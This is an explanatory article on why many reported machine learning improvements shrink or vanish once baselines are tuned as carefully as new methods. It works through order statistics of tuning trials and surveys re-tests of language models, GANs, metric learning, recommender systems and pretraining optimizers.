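# Why many claimed machine learning gains vanish under fair tuning, and what the low success rate of ideas means for automated research

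## What does it take to show that a new method beats an old one?

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model, today usually a neural network, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Much of the research proposes changes to this procedure, such as a new network design or a new rule for adjusting the parameters. The evidence is nearly always a comparison in which the researcher trains one model the old way and one the new way, scores both, and reports the difference.

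Many of these reported differences shrink or vanish when somebody repeats the comparison and takes as much care with the old method as with the new one. Ordinary experimental practice can produce such differences without any cheating, and much of the reason is simple probability.

### The parts of an experiment

Researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose among versions of it, and leave the test data untouched until the end, when they use it to compute the score they publish. Someone building a spam filter from 10,000 labelled emails might train on 8,000, use 1,000 to pick the best of a dozen versions, and use the last 1,000 to estimate how well that version will do on new mail. In practice, researchers are often less strict. The organisers of benchmarks (public tasks with a standard score) frequently withhold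 the test labels, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several well-known image and language systems whose developers chose their best version and reported its score on the same data.

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If the learning rate is too low, the model has barely learned anything when training stops, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. Researchers can't know the best value in advance, so they try several. Each try is a trial, and the tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of computation, used on one method. Testing every combination of ten learning rates and three values of another setting takes a budget of 30 trials.

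Two training runs with the same hyperparameters will differ because training involves chance. The random seed is a number that determines the chance elements, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. An image classifier might reach 93.5 per cent accuracy with one seed and 93.8 with another.

The existing method in a comparison is the baseline. An ablation measures how much one component of a new method contributes, by removing or swapping it and leaving the rest alone. If a new model with two novel components gains two points, and loses only a tenth of a point when the researcher removes one of them, the other probably produced most of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations on a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models. The researchers changed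 one component at a time and measured how much computation the model then needed to reach a fixed validation score. Most components individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate factors gave a predicted total gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the measured total was 7.9 times, so separately measured gains can overstate what the components achieve together.

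A factor of this kind is called a compute-equivalent gain. If the new method needs 100 hours on some machine to reach the score that the old method reaches in 300, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes one way to estimate the gain from published results, which is to find a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it, and divide the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. The ratio is a lower bound because the smaller model did better. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain more generally as a function f of the compute C, not necessarily constant, such that training the new way with C/f(C) matches training the old way with C.

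### How to get a gain out of nothing

Suppose two methods are equally good. When a researcher picks settings at random, each run's score is drawn from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of one point, whichever method is used. The researcher runs the old method once, then runs the new method 20 times and keeps the best result. On average, the old method scores 80 and the new one 81.87. The new method will come out ahead in 20 of every 21 such comparisons, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them use the new method.

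The 1.87 comes from the following calculation. If one trial scores at most x with probability Φ(x), then n independent trials all score at most x with probability Φ(x)^n. The expected best score from n trials is therefore the integral over all x of n · x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1), where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second best, third best and so on. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists such values for samples of up to 20, and a table from the University of Washington continues to 39.

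| Number of trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

The first few trials give most of the advantage. Five trials give an advantage of 1.16 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 20 adds only 0.10. In the example, a baseline with five trials would trail an equally good rival with 20 by about 0.70 of a point, and a baseline with 16 would trail by a tenth of a point. Small differences in the number of trials therefore do little harm. The harm comes from giving baselines only one or two trials, or none at all because the researcher copied the settings from an older paper.

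Real searches are not quite draws from a normal distribution. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 configurations (combinations of hyperparameter values) for each of three models. They found that near the best settings, the score behaves like a smooth bowl plus normal noise of constant size from random seeds. Because the bowl has a bottom, better settings can improve the average score only up to a limit, whereas the expected best of n normal draws keeps rising with n. The table is therefore best read as a rough guide to the size of the effect. If the winning trial had better settings, the model really is better and will stay better on retraining, but it may be a mistake to credit the new method, since the old one might have gained as much from the same search. An advantage that came from a lucky seed disappears when someone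 retrains the model.

### Reporting the curve instead of the winner

Researchers can fix this without extra experiments by reporting the expected best score as a function of the tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed this for language research in *Show Your Work* (2019). A researcher who has run, say, 50 random trials can use the 50 validation scores to estimate what the best score would have been, on average, after 1 trial, 2 trials, and so on up to 50. The calculation is the same as the one above, but with the observed scores in place of a normal curve. The estimate for n trials is a weighted sum of the observed scores, where the weight of each score v is the probability that the best of n draws equals v, which is P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n.

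In their simplest case, Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a plain statistical classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. After 50 trials each, the network's best validation accuracy was 40.5 per cent against 39.8, which would conventionally make it the better method. With fewer than about 10 trials, however, logistic regression had the higher expected score and varied less from one search to the next. They found the same dependence on budget in a dispute over ELMo, a pretrained language model that supplies representations of words to other programs. With less than two hours of computing, older and simpler word vectors did better than ELMo. Between about six hours and a day, it was best to use ELMo unchanged, as an earlier paper had recommended. With ten days, it was best to train ELMo further on the task.

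Few papers reported enough information to draw such a curve. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74 per cent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent reported how many trials it took to find them.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the first version of the estimate, the formula of Dodge and colleagues, is too low on average. Suppose three trials scored 70, 72 and 75, and we want the expected best of two. The formula in effect draws with replacement, so it can pick the 70 twice, and it returns 73.4. Tang and colleagues recommend the unbiased version, which averages the best score over the three actual pairs and gives 74.0. The bias can change which model appears better. In their simulation of two document classifiers with 25 trials, the biased curve put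 the wrong one ahead at budgets of 20 to 25.

A few dozen trials are not enough to estimate the curve precisely, whichever formula one uses. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two different samples of 25 trials from data on the same pair of classifiers and got contradictory answers about whether one ever overtakes the other. They supply confidence bands for the whole curve, so a reader can see whether the data show which model is better. With 48 trials per model, for example, the bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa did not overlap, and DeBERTaV3 performed better at every budget.

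### Four sources of false gains

The arithmetic above covers the case of an under-tuned baseline, which is probably the most widespread problem because authors have much more reason to work on their own method than on its rival. The standard example is the LSTM, an older design for language models that became competitive again once researchers tuned it thoroughly. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, the conclusion stands, and a win is ambiguous only when the winner had the larger budget. They also warn that equal trial counts do not guarantee fairness. If years of experience have narrowed the range of sensible settings for a familiar method, 20 trials go further with it than with a new one, which biases the comparison against the new method.

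Seed noise can produce a gain even when both methods have been tuned equally. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this noise on five tasks, rerunning training 200 times for each source of chance while holding the others fixed. How the examples were split between training and test sets caused the most variance. The parameters' starting values usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the entire hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting values. Together these fluctuations were about as large as the typical step from one published record to the next. With that much noise, comparing a single run of each method is close to worthless. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of chance as possible and estimating the probability that one method beats the other in a single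 run.

Selection on the test set means using the test data to choose a model's settings and then reporting the score on those same data. Textbooks treat this as a serious error, but until recently nobody had systematically measured how much it inflates scores. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of two image and three language benchmarks. For each combination of architecture and benchmark, they ran 30 separate searches of 30 random trials. From the 30 models in each search, they picked one winner by validation score and one by test score. Choosing on the test set raised the reported score for all 40 combinations, but in 35 of them the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, the average inflation was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches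 showed no inflation, almost always because both rules picked the same model.

Fregonara and colleagues found that the rankings of eight architectures hardly changed when methods were tuned on the test set instead of validation data. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, a single neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two, and the top architecture never changed. This result holds only when every method is tuned the same way. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, the language model DeBERTa-v3-small beat RoBERTa-base by 86.23 to 85.96 when both used validation data. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, their model would have scored 87.13 and ranked above DeBERTa. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only one modest random search at a time. They note that better search methods could inflate scores more, and that their design does not capture the effect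 of many groups reusing one test set over the years.

Unequal compute is the most obvious of the four. If a new method does twice as many calculations per training step, comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps gives it twice the compute, and more training would probably have improved the old method too. Comparing methods at equal numbers of tuning trials can be unfair for the same reason, because some trials use more compute than others. In the sentiment example, one training run took 39 seconds for the network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, on different hardware. Lourie, Cho and He therefore multiply the number of trials by the average compute per trial. When they did this for DeBERTaV3, they found weak evidence that keeping the default training length was better than tuning it.

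### What it means for an idea to work

An idea works if it beats a stated baseline at a stated scale of training, either by improving the score by more than run-to-run noise or by reaching the same score with less compute. The idea and the baseline must be tuned equally and evaluated the same way. The base rate is the share of ideas tried that pass this test against a well-tuned baseline.

The measured advantage of a new method can depend on the baseline and the scale of the comparison, so a claimed gain is incomplete unless it states both. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a modest level of quality and 29 at a more demanding level, which takes more compute to reach. When they compared the modern Transformer with one without several later refinements, the modern version's advantage stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

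*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came close to the best achievable result, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A careless comparison is therefore more likely to mislead on small models. The paper also re-examined whether the layers that rescale a Transformer's internal signals should sit before each processing block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). An influential 2019 study had favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plentiful data. *Small-Scale Experiments* tested at least 128 configurations of each design at each of three sizes. Pre-norm scaled better over that range, and post-norm was harder to tune throughout. Which design would do better at larger sizes depends on an assumption.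 If both approach the same final error as they grow, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own limit, the fitted curves predict that post-norm eventually overtakes it.

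## What happened when established model families were re-tested with equal tuning?

Starting in 2017, several research groups compared older and newer models from well-known families under the same conditions. The newer models usually lost much of their reported lead, and some did worse than the older ones. Three of the studies, on language models, image generators and image search, are detailed enough to show where the lead had come from.

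### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts new text, and lower is better. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words in that text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ). A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, the same as guessing at random among 60 words.

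The LSTM, introduced in 1997, is a recurrent network, which processes text in order and carries a memory from word to word. By 2017 two newer recurrent designs appeared to have beaten it. The recurrent highway network passes its memory through several processing steps for each word, and the NAS cell came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tuned all three with the same black-box tuner, a program that needs no knowledge of the model and chooses each new trial based on the scores of earlier ones. The tuner adjusted six or seven hyperparameters per model, including the learning rate and several rates of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation). Every design had the same total number of parameters, and the tuner ran until the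 scores stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM.

The main benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table also gives results for Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice as large.

| Design | Penn Treebank, best earlier result at similar size | Penn Treebank, re-tuned at 24 million parameters | Wikitext-2, re-tuned at 24 million parameters |
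|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM's perplexity fell by 10.7 points and the highway network's by only 3.2, which put the LSTM ahead. The re-tuned LSTM also beat the perplexity of 62.4 published for a NAS cell with 54 million parameters.

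To estimate how much of this could be luck, Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new random seeds. Chance in training accounted for about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. After also allowing for the limited size of the test data, they judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 over the highway network is well above that. Its lead of 1.4 over the NAS cell is less convincing, because they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the two were effectively tied at 59.5 and 59.7, although on Wikitext-2 the one-layer LSTM was ahead by 3.9.

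Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it heavily while developing it, which left less to gain. Another of their results supports this. Earlier papers had reported Wikitext-2 scores using settings chosen for the Penn Treebank. In their own test, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 when tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. This 10.4-point difference is larger than any gap between the three designs.

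Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) independently reached a similar result in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, training an ordinary three-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters to a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank. They used a different optimizer and chose their settings by trial and error, so the LSTM's strength did not depend on one group's tuner. Most of that strength came from techniques that reduce memorisation. When they stopped randomly dropping the weights that carry the memory forward, perplexity rose to 68.9, roughly the same as the best earlier LSTM. They did not try these techniques on the rival designs, so their result shows that the old baseline was too weak, but not that the LSTM is the best of the three.

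### Image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. In the original 2014 version, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real, and the generator learns to raise that probability for its own images. Many later papers changed this objective, or loss. In the Wasserstein GAN, for instance, the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score and learns to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. A refinement, WGAN-GP, penalizes scores that change too steeply between similar images.

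In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of these losses on four image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and faces. They used the same network design for every loss except one, which needs a different kind of discriminator. For each loss and collection, they tried 100 random settings, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor.

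Their measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pretrained image classifier converts real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

A lower FID is better. Two samples of real CIFAR-10 photographs have an FID of about 5. The FID rises when a generator leaves out whole kinds of image, but a program that only replayed stored training images would get a perfect score.

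Several habits had made earlier comparisons unreliable. Researchers often judged images by eye, which is subjective, or reported only the best of several runs. Using a rival model's recommended settings could also make it look worse than it was. The Wasserstein GAN had an FID of 154.5 on CIFAR-10 with its recommended settings, but averaged 55.2 after 100 tuning trials (lower is better).

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats the original in its "non-saturating" form. Their averages over the 50 reruns differ more than this suggests. On faces, WGAN-GP scored 30.0 against 55.0 for the original (lower is better), a difference many times larger than the variation between seeds. On digits, it did far worse than the original, at 20.3 against 6.8. The plain Wasserstein GAN had a lower average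 than the original on all four collections, though only by 0.1 on digits. The results support the claim that no loss is best on every collection, but they don't show that the losses are interchangeable.

The tuning budget mattered as much as the loss in many comparisons. Lucic and colleagues resampled from the 100 trials to estimate the best FID each loss would reach with fewer trials, much as Dodge and colleagues later did for language models. A loss that was worse at equal budgets often overtook a better one if it got more trials. They also ran a smaller search, with 50 trials from narrow ranges that had worked well on the clothing images. The original loss worked well with these ranges on the other collections too, but the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change. Someone with little compute might therefore do better with the original loss, even where the Wasserstein GAN is ahead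 after a long search.

In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison beyond losses to include ways of stabilising training, and released their code and trained models. The software library *StudioGAN* (2022) could assemble 30 existing GANs from common parts and test them on a common benchmark. Its benchmark showed real differences between complete systems. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and it was harder to train on collections whose classes differ greatly from one another.

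### Similarity learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into points in a space, so that images of the same thing lie close together. A shop can use this to let customers search by photograph, because the products nearest to a photograph probably look most like it. Researchers test the network on classes absent from its training data, such as new species of bird.

The oldest loss for this purpose, the contrastive loss of 2006, works on pairs. If d_p is the distance between two images of the same class and d_n the distance between images of different classes, the loss is [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊, where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. It penalizes the network when matching images are further apart than m_pos or non-matching ones are closer than m_neg. The triplet loss instead requires an anchor image to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching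 one by some margin. Over the following decade researchers published many alternatives and often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several faults in these comparisons:

- **Unequal networks.** One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network and compared its results with older ones from GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already found a correct nearest neighbour for 48.7 per cent of the bird images, against 41.1 per cent for GoogleNet.
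- **Undisclosed details.** The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters, which according to a comment in the code added two points on the bird images. The paper did not mention it.
- **Poor measures.** One popular clustering score gave an untrained GoogleNet 81 per cent on a set of product photographs, simply because the set has so many classes.
- **Selection on the test set.** Most papers had no validation data. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest.
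- **Badly implemented baselines.** Many papers copied low scores for the two classic losses that seem to have come from a 2016 paper. Its code used only a small part of the available pairs and triplets, and set the triplet margin to 1 when the best value is about 0.1.

For their own comparison, they tested 13 losses from 2006 to 2019, plus one combination of a loss with a method for picking informative pairs, using one pretrained network and three standard image sets. Each loss got 50 rounds of automated tuning. In every round, they split the training classes into four parts and trained four times, each time validating on a different part and training on the other three. They then ran each loss's best settings ten times and tested on classes that weren't used in tuning.

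The large gains disappeared under equal tuning. On the bird images, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest neighbour 68.1 per cent of the time, the highest average of any method. The best newer loss scored higher on cars, at 85.5 per cent against 81.8, and on products, at 76.2 against 73.1. These differences are several times the margins of error, so some of the newer losses are better on those two sets. The two winners, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition research, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out.

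### Four more re-tests

Researchers have run similar checks in other fields, including optimizers and modifications to the Transformer. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on earlier choices. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) examined semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied methods meant to keep a model accurate on data unlike its training data. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared programs that design networks with a program that picks designs at random.

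| Re-test | What they compared | How they ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 neural recommenders and several simple methods | 35 tuning trials for each simple method; published settings for the neural ones | Simple methods often beat 6 of the 7 |
| Oliver and colleagues | Semi-supervised methods and training on the labelled data alone | 1,000 tuning trials for each method | Gains shrank but remained |
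| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 9 algorithms, including ordinary training, on 7 datasets | One codebase, with three rules for choosing among trained models | Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art |
| Li and Talwalkar | Random search and ENAS, a leading search method | Two standard benchmarks; random search stopped poor candidates early | Random search did at least as well |

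The semi-supervised result is the most favourable to the newer methods. An earlier paper had reported that one of them, the Π-Model, cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85 to 12.36 per cent. With equal tuning, Oliver and colleagues measured a cut from 20.26 to 16.37 per cent. The gain shrank mostly because the baseline was better. The strongest method in their study reached 13.13 per cent, still about a third less error than training on labelled data alone. But they also pretrained the same network on a different labelled dataset and then trained it further on the CIFAR-10 labels, a comparison that papers on semi-supervised learning had seldom reported, and got 12.09 per cent.

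In recommender systems, the re-test could cover only 7 of the 18 papers that met its criteria, because the rest lacked working code or data. One of the seven methods, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple baselines, by 10 to 20 per cent, but its advantage over a well-tuned linear model depended on the measure. In a larger follow-up study, the same researchers found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*).

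### Can a re-test be unfair?

Re-tests also hold some settings fixed, and those settings can hurt one method more than another. Musgrave and colleagues used a batch size of 32 for every loss. FastAP, a loss that ranks the images within each batch, was among the worst on the bird images. When they raised the batch size to 256, it performed about as well as the others. They also tuned each loss's own settings but trained the network itself with the same learning rate for every loss, so a loss that needed a different rate would have looked worse than it is.

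A re-test can also underestimate a model by stopping training too early. This happened to the LSTM, the design whose reputation Melis and colleagues had done most to restore. On a third dataset, Enwik8, where the model predicts single characters, they trained for only 14 passes through the data, about a tenth as many as the inventors of the highway network had used. Their larger LSTM and highway network both scored 1.30 bits per character (lower is better), worse than the 1.27 already published for a highway network of that size. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, then trained an LSTM of nearly the same size for 50 passes and reached 1.232.

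The recommender study tuned the simple methods but kept the neural ones at their published settings, which left it open to the opposite of the usual complaint. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues defended this by arguing that the inventors of the neural methods had already found those settings to be the best on the same data with the same code. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how many trials the inventors ran, so the study did not compare the methods under equal tuning.

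A finding of no difference also requires an experiment precise enough to detect one. Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many examples are needed to measure an error rate. An estimate from n examples lies within p of the true rate with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2np²), so estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 examples. The semi-supervised methods often differed by about a point or less, and a researcher who really had only 1,000 labels could not set aside nearly that many for validation. Comparing two methods on the same examples removes some of the noise, but Oliver and colleagues found that this still did not distinguish the methods when validation sets were realistically small.

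Even a precise re-test covers only the conditions its designers chose. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and higher-resolution images might reveal differences between the losses that their experiments missed. In language modelling, Melis and colleagues found that their three recurrent designs performed similarly and thought such designs had much the same capacity. But architecture still mattered, as the Transformer, which has no recurrence, later overtook the tuned LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows as the required quality rises. An idea can also matter more outside the field that tested it. The NT-Xent loss was unremarkable in the comparison by Musgrave and colleagues, who point out that researchers also use it to learn from images without labels, where many of its rivals cannot work.

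A failed re-test therefore undermines the original evidence more than the idea itself. If a new loss beat only a badly implemented baseline, its published results give no reason to prefer it. It may still help at a larger scale or on other data, but showing that would require running the comparison there.

The inventors of re-tested methods have sometimes had a chance to respond. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that SpectralCF, a neural recommender, beat their best baseline by 50 per cent on the inventors' own split of a film-rating dataset. On a new random split, it did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films to everyone. The original test set was far more skewed towards popular films than a random sample would be. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the inventors about this skew and received no explanation. In the GAN study, Lucic and colleagues thanked the lead researchers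 behind the original GAN, WGAN-GP and another re-tested loss for discussions. Two of the three later helped re-test other people's methods, Ian Goodfellow in the semi-supervised study and Ishaan Gulrajani in the one on domain generalization.

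## Do faster optimizers and training methods keep their gains at equal compute?

Most of the reported gains from new optimizers shrank once somebody tuned the baseline properly, much as they did for the model families in the earlier re-tests. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training examples into a change in the model's parameters. A better rule could make training cheaper without changing the model's design or the data. This matters most in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining accounted for over 95 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training cost.

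About ten recent optimizers were claimed to train language models 1.4 to 3 times faster than AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with the same care in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, first released in 2025. No rival was more than 1.4 times faster, and on the largest models the best were only about 1.1 times faster.

### How an optimizer changes the parameters

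For each parameter, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would rise if that parameter increased. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a small distance against its gradient. But the gradient is noisy, because it comes from a single batch of examples, and its typical size varies greatly from one parameter to another. AdamW deals with both problems. At step t, with gradient g_t, it updates a parameter w as follows:

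m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − η λ w_t

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls the parameter towards zero with a strength set by λ. Dividing by √v̂ puts the updates to all parameters on the same scale, so if one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is steadily 10, both move by about η at each step.

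AdamW treats every parameter separately, but most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices, and newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap use that structure. Muon keeps a running average M of a matrix's gradients. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ gives the strength along each one. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ for the update. If the averaged gradient is 100 times stronger along one direction than along another, Muon still moves the matrix equally far along both. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

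Soap tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. It rotates the gradient to new axes on which those correlations nearly vanish, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the result back. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it does not store v, while Soap needs much more memory than AdamW. Both do more calculation per step than AdamW.

### Earlier re-tests

Doubts about new optimizers predate the current language models. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared 15 popular optimizers in more than 50,000 training runs. The best optimizer depended on the task, and trying several with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. Adam, AdamW's predecessor, remained a strong choice. Wen and colleagues conclude from this study that unequal tuning can explain most of the claimed speedups.

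In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested other ways to speed up training, using the older language models BERT and T5. Layer stacking starts with a shallow network and later copies its layers to make it deeper, so the early steps take less compute. Layer dropping skips some layers during training. Batch selection trains only on the examples that seem most useful, such as those the model predicts badly. They also tested the optimizers Lion and Sophia.

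Equal numbers of steps would not mean equal compute here, since dropping layers reduces the compute per step and batch selection has to evaluate examples that it then discards. Kaddour and colleagues therefore gave every method the same training time, converted to time on one reference machine to account for hardware differences. The gains vanished against ordinary training whose learning rate had fully decayed by the end of that time. Researchers normally lower the learning rate during a run, so a baseline planned for 24 hours but stopped after 12 still has a high learning rate and will score worse than one planned for 12 hours.

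The industry consortium MLCommons applies such rules in a standing competition called AlgoPerf. Entrants compete on how quickly they reach target scores on several training tasks with fixed hardware. To stop them from adjusting a method to each benchmark, one track requires a single hyperparameter search range for all the tasks, and the other bans tuning by hand. The first round had 18 submissions. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer closely related to Soap, won the first track, and a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won the second. Because AlgoPerf measures elapsed time, Shampoo's win shows that a matrix-based method can be faster even when its extra calculations are counted.

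### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Wen and colleagues trained Transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their smallest data budget was about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla optimal" after the model that popularised it, and the others were two, four and eight times as large. They tuned in three phases:

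1. In six small settings, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer. They tried all values of one hyperparameter while holding the rest fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped.
2. They picked out the hyperparameters that both mattered and had a best value that changed with scale. AdamW had four of these, including the learning rate and batch size, whereas Muon had only the learning rate. They tuned these again in six larger settings.
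3. They fitted a formula to the best values from all 12 settings and used it to choose hyperparameters for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size, with the smallest data budget, improved on the formula's choice by no more than 0.003.

In one AdamW search from the first phase, doubling the learning-rate warmup steps and halving the batch size cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Tuned Muon reached 3.224 with 300 million parameters and the same data budget. The two changes to AdamW therefore lowered the loss by 0.035, nearly as much as switching from tuned AdamW to Muon did.

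Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the other optimizer used, so it resembles a compute-equivalent gain but is measured in tokens.

| Type | Optimizers | Earlier claims | Result with equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
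| Adam with less noisy updates | NAdamW, Mars, Cautious | 2 times for Mars and Cautious | Small speedups, mostly below 1.2 |
| Memory-saving | Lion, Adam-mini | Mainly lower memory use | Close to AdamW, at most 5 per cent slower |
| Matrix-based | Muon, Soap, Kron, Scion | 2 times for Muon, 1.4 for Soap | About 1.3 up to 520 million parameters, never above 1.4 |
| Based on estimated curvature | Sophia | 2 times | No significant speedup below 500 million parameters |

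Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Many optimizer papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. So a new optimizer could have appeared to double training speed while being no better than a tuned AdamW.

Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make the comparison fair. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if the experiment has another flaw. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate.

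At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedups of Muon, Soap and NAdamW all fell to about 1.1. With the largest data budget, Muon averaged 66.98 per cent on ten standard benchmarks and AdamW 67.15, so Muon's small gain in loss did not raise its benchmark average above AdamW's. The speedups are measured in tokens, which leaves out the optimizer's own calculations. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that good software can keep the overhead of matrix-based methods below 10 per cent. Ignoring that overhead is reasonable for a speedup of 1.4, but an overhead near 10 per cent would cancel a speedup of 1.1.

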